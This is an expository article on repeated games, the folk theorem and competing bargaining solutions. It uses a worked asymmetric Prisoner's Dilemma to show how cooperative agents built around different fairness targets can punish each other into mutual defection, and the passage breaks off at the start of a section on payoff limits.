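# When cooperative agents enforce different fair outcomes in repeated games

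## Why repeated games have many fair outcomes

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision round after round, and each can respond to what the other did before. This lets self-interested players cooperate, because a player who cheats today can expect to be punished later. There are usually many ways to cooperate, and some suit one player better than the other. Two agents may therefore both be willing to cooperate and to punish cheating, yet disagree about which deal is fair. Each then keeps to its own version of the deal, which can look like cheating to the other. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement, meaning disagreement over which principle should select among mutually beneficial outcomes. They are concerned with AI systems that separate companies train to negotiate on their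 behalf, but the problem comes from the structure of repeated games and would arise for any players.

### An example game and its threat point

The stage game is the game that the players repeat in every round. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each pair below lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
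| **Row cooperates** | (2, 3) | (−0.5, 8) |
| **Row defects** | (2.5, −1) | (0, 0) |

Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect and get nothing, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. The payoffs are deliberately lopsided. Column gains 5 points by defecting against a cooperator, while Row gains only half a point. Stastny and colleagues point out that in a symmetric game every impartial principle recommends the same even-handed solution, so the players have little to disagree about.

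When the game has no foreseeable end, a simple way to value play is by the average payoff per round. This is the total payoff over the first *T* rounds divided by *T*, as *T* grows without limit. No finite stretch of rounds affects this average, however good or bad its payoffs.

Suppose Column wants only to keep Row's payoff down, and Row responds as well as it can. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row can earn 2.5*q* on average by defecting, so Column does the most damage by never cooperating, which leaves Row with 0. By the same reasoning, Row can hold Column to 0 and no lower. The pair (0, 0) is the game's threat point, also known as the minimax payoffs or, in bargaining theory, the disagreement point. In this game, these are also the payoffs from mutual defection. When the threat point is less obvious, it can be found by solving two zero-sum games, one in which Column tries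 to minimize Row's payoff and one in which Row tries to minimize Column's.

Players who meet repeatedly can combine the four entries of the table. If they alternate between two of them, each player earns the average of the two, and by mixing all four in different proportions they can reach any weighted average of the four. On a graph with Row's average payoff *x* on the horizontal axis and Column's average payoff *y* on the vertical axis, the reachable pairs fill a four-sided figure with the table's entries at its corners.

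The upper right edge of this figure is the Pareto frontier, where neither player can gain unless the other loses. It consists of two straight pieces that meet at mutual cooperation, (2, 3). The piece that runs up and left towards (−0.5, 8) follows *y* = 7 − 2*x*, so Column gains two points for every point that Row gives up. The piece that runs down and right towards (2.5, −1) follows *y* = 19 − 8*x*, so Column loses eight points for every point that Row gains. The frontier reaches Row's threat payoff at (0, 7) and Column's at (2.375, 0). Every reachable pair that gives both players more than 0 is an enforceable outcome, and these pairs fill the area with corners (0, 0), (0, 7), (2, 3) and (2.375, 0), excluding the two sides on the axes.

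### The folk theorem

The folk theorem justifies the word "enforceable". It got its name because it was common knowledge among game theorists before anyone published it. For two players who care about average payoffs, the theorem states that every enforceable outcome results from some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

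The proof in *Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, builds strategies around a repeating cycle of moves whose average payoffs match the desired outcome, or come as close to it as one likes. Each player uses a trigger strategy: it follows the cycle until it sees the other deviate, and then punishes. Suppose the cycle is mutual cooperation in every round, and the punishment is to defect forever. If Column defects once, it gets 8 instead of 3 in that round, but at most 0 in every later round. Over endless rounds, the extra 5 points add nothing to its average, which falls from 3 to 0. If Row defected, its average would fall from 2 to 0 in the same way. The same reasoning works for any cycle that gives each player more than its threat payoff. *Repeated Games* suggests reading the cycle as a social norm backed by the threat of punishment.

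A threat works only if the punisher would carry it out. In the example the punisher would, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game, so a player who cooperates while the other defects only hurts itself. Punishment can also be temporary. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes an older version of the proof in which the players punish just long enough to wipe out the deviator's gain and then return to the cycle. Two rounds of mutual defection are enough to wipe out Column's 5 extra points, because in each round it loses the 3 points it would have earned by cooperating.

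Fudenberg and Maskin also proved that in two-player games the theorem still holds when players value the future less than the present, as long as they are patient enough. With permanent punishment, Column will keep cooperating if it values each round at least 0.625 times as much as the one before. At 0.625, getting 8 now is worth the same as getting 3 in every round. Row has less to gain by cheating, so 0.2 is enough. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, even one a million rounds away, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round.

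The proof works equally well for every enforceable outcome, so it doesn't show how the players will or should behave. The same threats that support mutual cooperation also support (0.1, 6.7), where Column gets nearly everything, and (0.1, 0.1), which leaves both players far worse off than they need be. One question in the lecture notes is whether game theory loses all its predictive power at this point. Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, call the possibly infinite number of enforceable payoffs a conceptual drawback. They deal with it by choosing one, the egalitarian solution, and concede that one could justify others, such as the Nash bargaining solution.

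So a cooperative agent needs a principle from outside the folk theorem to choose its target, the outcome that it computes, plays towards and enforces. Computing the target need not be hard, since Littman and Stone turned the theorem into an efficient algorithm in 2005, but which principle to use is a separate question.

### Four principles and their targets

Bargaining theorists have compared such principles since *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) set out the problem in its modern form. One can write each principle as a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for both players together, and then choose the feasible outcome with the best score. The scores mostly depend on gains over the threat point. Here the threat point is (0, 0), so the gains are *x* and *y*.

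The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two gains, min(*x*, *y*). It goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). On the example's frontier, the smaller gain is largest where the two gains are equal. Setting *y* = *x* in *y* = 19 − 8*x* gives *x* = 19/9, so each player gets about 2.11. Mutual cooperation alone leaves Row with 2 and Column with 3, so Row needs a little more. The players can equalise their gains by repeating a cycle of seven rounds of mutual cooperation and two rounds in which only Row defects. Over the nine rounds, Row's total is 14 + 5 = 19 and Column's is 21 − 2 = 19.

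The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains, *x* · *y*. Along the upper piece of the frontier, the product is *x*(7 − 2*x*). It reaches its maximum of 6.125 at *x* = 1.75, where Column gets 3.5. The product is 6 at mutual cooperation and about 4.46 at the egalitarian solution. The cycle that produces the Nash gains has nine rounds of mutual cooperation and one in which only Column defects.

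In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule based on each player's aspiration, which is the most it could get while the other still receives at least its threat payoff. In the example, the aspirations are 2.375 for Row and 7 for Column. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome that gives both players the same fraction of their aspirations. Here that fraction is about 0.596, and the outcome is about (1.41, 4.17). Column alone defects in 11 of every 47 rounds, and both players cooperate in the rest.

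Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, mentions a variant of this rule that measures aspirations by the best payoff anywhere in the game, even if the other player would never accept it. Stastny and colleagues give a formula of this type, which raises the aspirations to 2.5 and 8 and moves the target to about (1.35, 4.31).

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum *x* + *y*. On the upper piece of the frontier the sum is 7 − *x*, so it grows as Row's payoff shrinks. Unrestricted, the rule selects (−0.5, 8), where Column defects in every round and Row always cooperates. Row would do better to defect for ever. Kıbrıs notes that one can repair the rule by restricting it to outcomes that give nobody less than the threat payoff. The restricted rule selects (0, 7), where only Column defects in four rounds out of five and both players cooperate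 in the remaining one. This still gives Row exactly its threat payoff, so Row would lose nothing by being punished, and the outcome lies just outside the enforceable set.

| Principle | Row's average | Column's average | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 2.11 | 2.11 | 7 rounds both cooperate, 2 only Row defects |
| Nash | 1.75 | 3.5 | 9 rounds both cooperate, 1 only Column defects |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1.41 | 4.17 | 36 rounds both cooperate, 11 only Column defects |
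| Largest sum (restricted) | 0 | 7 | 1 round both cooperate, 4 only Column defects |

None of the four selects plain mutual cooperation. Every target in the table includes rounds in which one player defects and the other accepts this. An agent with a different target has no reason to see those rounds as part of a fair deal.

### What each principle gives up

People usually defend a bargaining rule by appealing to axioms, which are general properties that a good rule should have. Two that are hardly disputed are Pareto optimality, which requires an outcome where no player could gain without another losing, and symmetry, which requires treating players alike when their positions are alike. All four principles satisfy both axioms, with one minor exception. If the frontier has a flat or vertical stretch, the egalitarian rule can choose an outcome where one player could still gain without the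 other losing. Three further axioms are disputed.

Scale invariance requires that the outcome not depend on the units used for a player's payoffs. A utility function records one person's preferences and, as Nash stressed, those preferences determine it only up to a change of scale. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions satisfy this axiom, but the egalitarian and utilitarian rules do not. In the example, halving all of Column's payoffs changes nothing about what Column prefers, yet the egalitarian rule now gives each player 1.75. In Column's old units that is 3.5, which is exactly the Nash bargaining solution. The utilitarian rule now ranks all points on the upper piece of the frontier equally. A defender of equal gains can accept this sensitivity to units, because equality makes sense only if the two players' payoffs can be compared, as they might be if both were sums of money. Whether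 that comparison is legitimate depends on facts about the players that are not in the payoff table.

Contraction independence is the principle that if players would choose some outcome, they should still choose it when other outcomes become unavailable. Nash's rule satisfies this, as do the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's does not. Suppose a regulation caps Column's average at 5. Their rule's original target of (1.41, 4.17) is still available, but Column's aspiration drops from 7 to 5, and the target moves to about (1.71, 3.59). Nash thought that two people who agree on a fair bargain should not mind losing options they had already passed over. Those who side with Kalai and Smorodinsky reply that what a player could have hoped for is relevant to what it can fairly claim.

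The third axiom, strong monotonicity, requires that no player lose when the set of possible agreements grows. Only the egalitarian rule satisfies it. If Column's payoff from lone defection rises from 8 to 12, the set grows and the egalitarian target stays the same, but Row's payoff drops from 1.75 to about 1.42 under the Nash solution and from 1.41 to about 1.29 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Stastny and colleagues list the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as satisfying a property of this kind, but Kıbrıs states that it does not, and the calculation supports Kıbrıs. Unlike the Nash solution, Kalai-Smorodinsky does satisfy a weaker condition, individual monotonicity, under which a player must not lose from an expansion that leaves the other player's aspiration unchanged.

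No fifth rule can keep all of these properties, because Nash proved that only his own solution combines Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence, and that solution violates monotonicity. The example shows why the four axioms lead to Nash's solution. Scale invariance lets us measure Row's payoff in units of 1.75 and Column's in units of 3.5. The Nash point then becomes (1, 1), and no reachable pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. Now suppose a larger game offers every pair adding up to at most 2, down to some common floor. That game is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality together require (1, 1). The real game offers only some of those pairs, but (1, 1) is among them, so contraction independence requires the players to keep it.

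Similar theorems characterize the other two bargaining solutions. If individual monotonicity replaces contraction independence, the only rule that satisfies the axioms is Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If strong monotonicity is required instead, Pareto optimality is slightly weakened, and scale invariance is reduced to the requirement that adding a constant to a player's payoffs makes no difference, the only rule left is the egalitarian one. The utilitarian rule satisfies neither scale invariance nor monotonicity, and in its plain form it doesn't guarantee that each player does at least as well as at the threat point. But it gives the largest total payoff, which matters most where one player can compensate the other afterwards.

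A designer can therefore make a respectable argument for any of these targets, but the choice affects how much each player gets. Row does best under the egalitarian solution and worse at each step down the table, while Column's ranking is the reverse. Moving from the egalitarian to the Nash solution lowers Row's payoff by 0.36 per round and raises Column's by 1.39. Yet Row would still get 1.75 per round under the Nash solution, and Column would get 2.11 under the egalitarian solution, while mutual defection would give both players zero.

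## How two agents come to compute different targets

A designer who wants an agent to cooperate in repeated games can use a published algorithm that picks a target, turns it into a schedule of moves and adds punishments to enforce it. The target differs from one algorithm to another. Even designers who agree on a principle for choosing the target can differ about the units of payoff, the threat point, the other player's payoffs or the order of moves, and any of these differences can bring their agents into conflict.

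### From threats to a schedule

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) presents an algorithm for two players who care about average payoffs. According to *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (Andersen and Conitzer, 2013), the algorithm computes how far each player can push down the other's payoff, then looks for a mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than these minimum payoffs. The survey *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) notes that the result is a pair of finite automata. An automaton here is a short list of states, each with a move to play and a rule for choosing the next state. One loop of states plays the cooperative cycle, and other states carry out the punishment.

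Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm, FolkEgal, extends the method to stochastic games, where a single round can consist of many moves in changing situations. It also works for the simpler case of one move per round, so we can follow it through the example game.

FolkEgal first solves the two zero-sum games that determine the threat point. Their solutions also give the attack strategies that the players later use as punishments. In the example, each player's attack strategy is to defect in every round.

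The next step is to search for the egalitarian solution, starting from the best outcome for Column, (−0.5, 8), and the best for Row, (2.5, −1). With weights of 0.75 on Row's payoff and 0.25 on Column's, these two outcomes both score 1.625, but mutual cooperation, (2, 3), scores 2.25. Because Column gains more than Row from mutual cooperation, this outcome replaces (−0.5, 8) as one end of the search. Weights of 8/9 and 1/9 give (2, 3) and (2.5, −1) the same score, and no other outcome scores higher with these weights. The egalitarian solution must therefore lie on the line between these two outcomes, at the point where both players gain 19/9.

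The algorithm then calculates how often to play each end of the line, which produces the nine-round egalitarian cycle. Finally, it adds the attack strategies, so that if one player leaves the cycle, the other defects from then on.

Only the search for the target depends on a view of fairness. A designer could replace it with a search for the largest product of gains, the alternative that Munoz de Cote and Littman mention, and keep everything else. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes Littman and Stone's earlier algorithm as computing the Nash solution. If that is correct, two closely related algorithms that share an author would give the players in the example different targets.

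Both algorithms return a pair of strategies, one for each player, that is guaranteed to be an equilibrium. Two companies that build their agents separately will each install only one strategy from a pair. If the two strategies come from different pairs, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Algorithms with other targets

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Ordinary tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. The approximate Markov version handles games where cooperation takes a long sequence of moves and no single action counts as "cooperate".

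The designer trains two policies in self-play, where the agent learns by playing against a copy of itself. Each copy receives the sum of both players' rewards while learning the cooperative policy, and only its own reward while learning the punishing policy. During play, the agent estimates how much the other player gains by departing from the cooperative policy and keeps a running total. If the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the punishing policy for long enough that the other player loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

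The target here is the largest sum. In the example, the payoffs with the largest sum are (−0.5, 8), which Column's agent could not enforce because Row would rather be punished. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, make the same objection using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the largest sum gives one player 0.1, although that player could guarantee itself 0.3 without any cooperation. The sum has still been a common choice. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, also aim for it in one version of their learning scheme.

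Lerer and Peysakhovich call the sum natural for the symmetric games they study, and point out that a designer can replace it with another objective without changing the rest of the algorithm. They also assume that all cooperative policies divide the total in the same way. Without that assumption, they write, the players would have a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem, because they would need to agree on how to split the gains. The paper leaves this question open.

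Crandall and Goodrich use the Nash bargaining solution as a yardstick. Their learning algorithm, M-Qubed, observes the other player's moves but not its payoffs, so it can't compute a joint target in advance. They judge it by a "level of compromise", after rescaling each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1:

level of compromise = (average payoff − guaranteed payoff + 1) / (Nash payoff − guaranteed payoff + 1)

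The guaranteed payoff is what the player can secure without help. A score of 1 means the player did as well as under the Nash solution. Crandall and Goodrich report that M-Qubed approaches this score in many games against a copy of itself. But if two players reached the egalitarian solution in the example, Row would score about 1.08 and Column about 0.89, so by this measure Column's agent would have failed to find a good compromise.

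Crandall and Goodrich also describe an older algorithm, Manipulator, that does compute the Nash solution and enforces it for a certain number of rounds. If the other player doesn't respond, Manipulator tries to learn a good reply to that player's strategy, and if that fails too, it falls back on its guaranteed payoff. Crandall and Goodrich don't think every self-interested agent should aim for the same equilibrium, since an agent can sometimes get more than the Nash solution would give it.

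In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) moved further away from a fixed target. Their algorithms S++ and S# start by computing a set of strategies, called experts, which includes several equilibrium strategies. The agent also has an aspiration level, which is the average payoff it estimates it can achieve. It selects an expert that could meet this aspiration, follows it for some rounds, and adjusts the aspiration based on the payoffs it received. Suppose an agent playing as Column had experts for both schedules in the example and an aspiration of 3. It would consider the Nash schedule but not the egalitarian one until low payoffs had lowered its aspiration to about 2.11.

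Andersen and Conitzer's algorithm uses no principle of fairness. To save time in very large games, it tries randomly chosen punishments, then searches the game's outcomes until it finds one that gives each player at least as much as they would get if punished. In the example, if the punishment is defection, a search in random order could stop at either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

### Where mismatches come from

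Two agents can end up with different targets most obviously because they use different fairness principles, but also for other reasons. The table shows how some of these other reasons affect the egalitarian and Nash targets in the example. All payoffs are in the original units.

| What the designer assumes | Egalitarian target | Nash target |
|---|---|---|
| The example as given | (2.11, 2.11) | (1.75, 3.5) |
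| Column's points count double | (2.24, 1.12) | (1.75, 3.5) |
| Both players' payoffs run from 0 to 1 | (1.4, 4.2) | (1.75, 3.5) |
| The threat point is (0, 1) | (2, 3) | (1.5, 4) |
| Column gets 6, not 8, from defecting alone | (2.11, 2.11) | (2, 3) |

If the designers differ only over the principle, one agent plays for the egalitarian target in the first row and the other for the Nash target. Over 90 rounds, Row defects alone 20 times under the egalitarian schedule, and Column defects alone 9 times under the Nash schedule. Each of these defections violates the other schedule.

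Two designers who both favour the egalitarian solution may still measure payoffs in different units. If one of them counts Column's points double, equal gains require *x* = 2*y*. Substituting this into *y* = 19 − 8*x* gives a target of about (2.24, 1.12). Any point on the frontier where both players gain something is the egalitarian solution under some choice of units.

Designers may also rescale payoffs for convenience, without thinking of it as a decision about fairness. Crandall and Goodrich, for example, assume that each player's lowest possible payoff is 0 and its highest is 1. In the example, Row's payoffs span 3 points and Column's span 9, so equal gains on the new scale require *y* = 3*x*, and the egalitarian target becomes (1.4, 4.2), almost the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Rescaling affects the sum even more, moving its maximum from (−0.5, 8) to mutual cooperation. An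 agent trained to maximise the sum could therefore behave quite differently depending on whether its designer had normalised the rewards. Rescaling doesn't move the Nash target, which is a practical argument for using it when designers can't agree on a common unit.

The Nash target does depend on the threat point. Suppose Column could earn 1 point per round by leaving the game and dealing with somebody else, but only Column's designer takes this into account. Column's agent then uses the threat point (0, 1) and maximises *x*(*y* − 1). On the upper piece of the frontier this equals *x*(6 − 2*x*), which is largest at *x* = 1.5, so Column's agent expects to get 4 points per round, while Row's agent expects it to get 3.5. Under the egalitarian principle, the same outside option makes mutual cooperation the target, because Row and Column each get 2 points more than at the threat point.

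Agents can also compute different threat points because they plan different punishments. Andersen and Conitzer argue that a punishment doesn't have to be as harsh as possible, as long as it makes the other player regret deviating. But a milder punishment leaves the punished player with more. If both players punish by choosing each of their two moves with equal probability, Row can still earn 1.25 per round and Column can earn 4. Column would then rather be punished than accept 3 from mutual cooperation, and the Nash target moves to about (1.38, 4.25).

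Some calculations leave out the threat point. In one example, Stastny and colleagues measure egalitarian welfare by the smaller of the two payoffs, without subtracting what each player can guarantee itself. The game is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which the players get nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose Bach, Row gets 4 and Column gets 1, and if both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. The smaller payoff is highest when both always choose Stravinsky. Row can guarantee itself 4/3 and Column only 2/3. To equalise their gains over these amounts, the players would have to choose Bach in two rounds out of nine and Stravinsky in the rest, which gives Row an average of about 2.44 and Column about 1.78.

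An agent also needs to know what each outcome is worth to the other player, and it may be wrong about this. Crandall and Goodrich give a table of one player's payoffs that could belong to a purely competitive game, a game where both players want the same thing, or a game with some conflict of interest. In the running example, suppose both agents use the Nash bargaining solution, but Row's agent believes that Column gets 6 from defecting alone, when Column actually gets 8. Row's agent then computes the upper piece of the frontier as *y* = 5.4 − 1.2*x*, along which the product of the gains rises all the way to mutual cooperation. It therefore expects cooperation in every round, while Column's agent, which knows its own payoffs, computes a schedule in which it defects in one round out of ten.

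Even very small errors in estimating payoffs can change an agent's target substantially. Tossou and colleagues study an algorithm that aims for the egalitarian solution while it learns the payoffs from noisy samples. In one case they describe, the evidence fits two games, one with its egalitarian solution at (½ + ε, ½ + ε) and the other with its solution at (½, 1). However small the error ε is, confusing these games changes one player's payoff by almost half a point on a scale from 0 to 1. They give this as the reason that the total shortfall from ideal play after *T* rounds grows at least in proportion to *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, faster than the √*T* typical of an agent learning alone.

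Finally, two agents can have the same target but disagree about the order of the rounds. The Nash cycle has ten rounds, and Column's single defection could come in any of them. If each agent chose the position at random, they would agree only one time in ten. The egalitarian cycle has 36 possible orders, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky cycle has more than 17 billion. If the agents use trigger strategies that check each move, a defection in the wrong round starts a punishment, even though the average payoffs would have matched the target.

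The algorithm can settle the order of play. Tossou and colleagues have both copies of their agent play whichever pair of moves has fallen furthest behind its intended share of the rounds. This fixes the order, but only for agents that share the rule and the target. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat is more tolerant because it measures deviations by their value rather than by the moves themselves. If Column defects earlier than the agent expects, the agent records a debit of 5 points, then cancels it when Column later cooperates in the round the agent had set aside for the defection. With a threshold above 5 points, the two schedules can coexist, but Column could also exploit the threshold to keep 5 points that it never returns.

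### Why symmetric games hide the problem

A game is symmetric if, whenever the players can reach a pair of payoffs, they can also reach it with the roles exchanged. Burkov and Chaib-draa use a typical symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player loses 1. Mutual cooperation maximizes the smaller gain, the product of the gains and their sum, and it is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The threat point is the same for both players, and the schedule repeats a single pair of moves, so the agents can't disagree about the order. Two agents with different principles will therefore cooperate perfectly in this game, and testing them on it won't reveal that they could clash in others.

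Agents can still compute different targets if their designers use different units for the payoffs. If one designer counts Column's points double in this game, that designer's egalitarian target moves from (2, 2) to about (2.29, 1.14), and Row is scheduled to defect alone in two of every seven rounds. Researchers rarely encounter this in tests because they write one payoff table for both agents.

In some symmetric games, no single outcome treats the players equally. In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the players get (3, 2) from one option and (2, 3) from the other. Stastny and colleagues suggest that the players toss a fair coin that both can see, which gives each of them 2.5 on average. They argue that every impartial welfare function recommends this, but the sum of payoffs only permits it, because the total is 5 whichever option the players choose. Without a shared coin or similar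 signal, the players still have to decide whose preferred option comes first. FolkEgal also leaves the order of turns open in one of its test games, a version of Chicken in which two players on a grid both want to use the central path. Its solution gives each player the central path half of the time. Munoz de Cote and Littman suggest strict alternation as one way to do this, but two separately built agents could both start with their own turn.

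An asymmetric test game may not reveal a difference in principle either. Munoz de Cote and Littman included one in which player A can't reach the nearer of its goals unless player B lets it through. FolkEgal mixes an outcome worth 32.13 to A and 42.13 to B with another worth 85 to A and −10 to B, so that each player gets about 37.2. Along the line between these two outcomes, A gains almost exactly as much as B loses, so the Nash bargaining solution is about (37.4, 36.9), and an agent aiming for it would be hard to distinguish from FolkEgal. An agent that maximised the sum, restricted to outcomes that give neither player less than its threat payoff, would aim for about 74.9 for A and nothing for B. In the running example, by contrast, neither piece of the frontier trades the players' payoffs one for one, so the egalitarian and Nash targets differ.

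## What happens when each agent punishes the other's deviation

Suppose two companies have built agents for the example game. Row's agent enforces the egalitarian schedule, which has seven rounds of mutual cooperation followed by two in which only Row defects. Column's agent enforces the Nash schedule, which has nine rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one in which only Column defects. Both agents know all the payoffs and agree that the threat point is (0, 0). Each uses a trigger strategy, checking every move and punishing any deviation forever.

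### The clash round by round

| Round | Row | Column | Payoffs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | cooperates | cooperates | (2, 3) each round | Both schedules require it |
| 8 | defects | cooperates | (2.5, −1) | Row follows its schedule, and so does Column |
| 9 | defects | defects | (0, 0) | Row follows its schedule, Column punishes |
| 10 onwards | defects | defects | (0, 0) each round | Both punish |

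In round 8, Row's agent makes the first of its two scheduled defections. Column's schedule has both players cooperating until round 10, so Column's agent treats this as a breach and punishes it by defecting from round 9 on. Row's agent defects again in round 9, as its schedule requires, and expects Column to cooperate. It treats Column's defection as a breach and punishes it from round 10 on.

After eight rounds Row has 16.5 points and Column has 20, and neither ever earns another point. Their averages per round fall to about 0.17 and 0.2 by round 100 and continue towards zero. Row's agent was aiming for 2.11 per round and Column's for 3.5.

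Reordering the rounds wouldn't have prevented this. Row never defects under the Nash schedule but defects twice in every nine rounds under the egalitarian one, so the two schedules conflict by round 8 at the latest.

Neither agent cheated by its own standard. Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a compliant behaviour, a test for deviations, and a punishment. Row's agent complied with its norm until Column defected in round 9, and Column's agent complied with its own throughout, since that norm required it to punish Row. The agents disagree about which of them broke the agreement first because each judges by its own schedule.

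The test for deviations uses only the history of play, not the reasons for moves, so it can't distinguish a defection that belongs to a fair schedule from an attempt to exploit the other player. Stastny and colleagues warn that agents may confuse normative disagreement with defection, and they saw this in one of their simulated games, where an agent punished moves that served an impartial welfare function.

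Column's agent could wait to see what Row does next. An egalitarian partner would go back to cooperating in round 10, while a player who preferred to defect would not. But by then Column would have twice received −1 instead of 3, and the pattern would still be weak evidence that Row is egalitarian, because a cheat who had worked out how much Column would tolerate could also defect in two rounds out of nine.

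### What the punishment adds to the damage

The difference between the schedules does little harm by itself. Suppose neither agent punished and each followed its own schedule. The combined pattern would repeat every 90 rounds. In those 90 rounds, both would cooperate in 63, Row alone would defect in 18, Column alone in 7, and both in 2. Row would average 1.86 and Column 2.52. Mutual cooperation would be better for both, but Row would still get more than the 1.75 it would get by accepting the Nash target, and Column would get more than the 2.11 it would get by accepting the egalitarian one.

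Almost all the loss in the clash therefore comes from the punishments, but an agent that never punishes is easy to exploit. If Row's agent followed the egalitarian schedule whatever Column did, Column could defect in every round and average 6.22, leaving Row with a loss.

A natural compromise is to punish for a limited time and then start again. Suppose the clash leads to *m* rounds of mutual defection, after which both agents return to the first round of their schedules. The same quarrel then recurs every 8 + *m* rounds, and the averages are

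Row: 16.5 / (8 + *m*)  Column: 20 / (8 + *m*)

| Rounds of mutual defection (*m*) | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Accepting the other's target instead | 1.75 | 2.11 |

If mutual defection lasts one round, each player still does slightly better than by accepting the other's target. That round is round 9, in which Column punishes but Row is only taking its second scheduled defection, so Row's agent hasn't punished yet. If mutual defection lasts two rounds or more, each player would do better to accept the other's target.

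### What a joint restart assumes

These averages assume that both agents stop punishing at the same time. They would not if each counted its own punishment, because Column's starts in round 9 and Row's in round 10. Suppose each agent punishes for six rounds and then returns to the start of its schedule. Six rounds is the shortest punishment that lets Row's agent enforce the egalitarian schedule. If the punishment lasted only five, Column could cooperate for six rounds, defect in the seventh and then go through the punishment, which would give it 26 points every 12 rounds, or about 2.17 per round.

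Column's agent finishes punishing after round 14 and cooperates in round 15, but Row's agent has one round of punishment left, so it defects. Column's agent treats this as a new breach and starts another six rounds of punishment in round 16, when Row's agent returns to cooperation. Row's agent then registers a breach too. The two agents stay one round apart forever, repeating a seven-round cycle in which Row defects alone once, Column defects alone once, and both defect five times. Row earns 2 points per cycle and Column earns 7, so they average about 0.29 and 1 per round.

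To restart together, then, the agents need to recognise each other's punishments as punishments and agree on when a punishment began and how long it should last. *Normative Modules* (2024), which proposes a design for agents that learn norms, similarly describes the problem left open by the folk theorem as one of coordinating on a single trigger strategy, including when to punish and how much.

Some proofs build this agreement into the strategies. *CoopEval* (2026), a study of language-model agents in social dilemmas, contains a proof in which each agent labels every player, including itself, "good" or "bad". An agent that has broken the rule therefore knows that the others will punish it, and doesn't mistake their punishment for a new offence. This works because all the agents use the same rule to assign the labels. In the clash, Row's agent would still label itself good after round 8, while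 Column's agent would label it bad.

Other strategies can recover without counting rounds. Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, studied players who each receive a sometimes incorrect signal of what the other did. A simple strategy called Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats a player's last move if it gave a high payoff and changes it otherwise. Romero shows that two players using this strategy return to cooperation after an incorrect signal. In the example, if Row defected alone by mistake, Row would do well and defect again, while Column would do badly and switch to defection. Both would then get nothing and switch back to cooperation.

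Row's defection in round 8 is part of its schedule, unlike a mistaken signal, which is an accident the players have no reason to repeat. So even if they restart in perfect coordination, the same conflict returns eight rounds later.

### When each agent enforces the target that favours the other

When the agents swap principles, Row's agent enforces the Nash schedule and Column's agent enforces the egalitarian one. The Nash schedule has Row cooperate in every round and Column defect in every tenth. The egalitarian schedule has Column cooperate in every round and Row defect in two out of nine. Each agent therefore intends to cooperate in every round and expects the other to defect occasionally.

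The agents still clash if they check every move. In round 8, Column's agent expects Row to defect, but Row cooperates. Column gets 3 instead of the −1 in its schedule, but Column's agent still punishes from round 9 because the move doesn't match. Row's agent sees Column defect a round earlier than Row's schedule allows, and both defect from round 10 on. The long-run averages are again (0, 0), this time because Row didn't take an advantage that Column was offering.

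A sensible designer would have each agent punish only deviations that harm it. Column's agent then doesn't punish Row's cooperation in round 8, and Row's agent doesn't punish Column's in round 10. The agents cooperate forever and get (2, 3). Row's agent was aiming for 1.75 and Column's for 2.11, so both players get more than their agents were aiming for.

The same change doesn't help in the original clash, because both deviations are harmful. Row's defection in round 8 makes Column lose 4 points, and Column's punishment in round 9 makes Row lose the 2.5 points it expected.

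The outcome therefore depends on which agent uses which principle. Play leads to (0, 0) when Row uses the egalitarian solution and Column uses the Nash solution, but to (2, 3) when they swap principles and tolerate harmless deviations. We should expect the first assignment if each company chooses a principle based on its own payoff, because Row does better under the egalitarian solution and Column does better under the Nash solution.

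### The most that mismatched agents can get

Stastny and colleagues derive an upper limit on what two agents can earn when they enforce different targets. The limit follows from the definition of an equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

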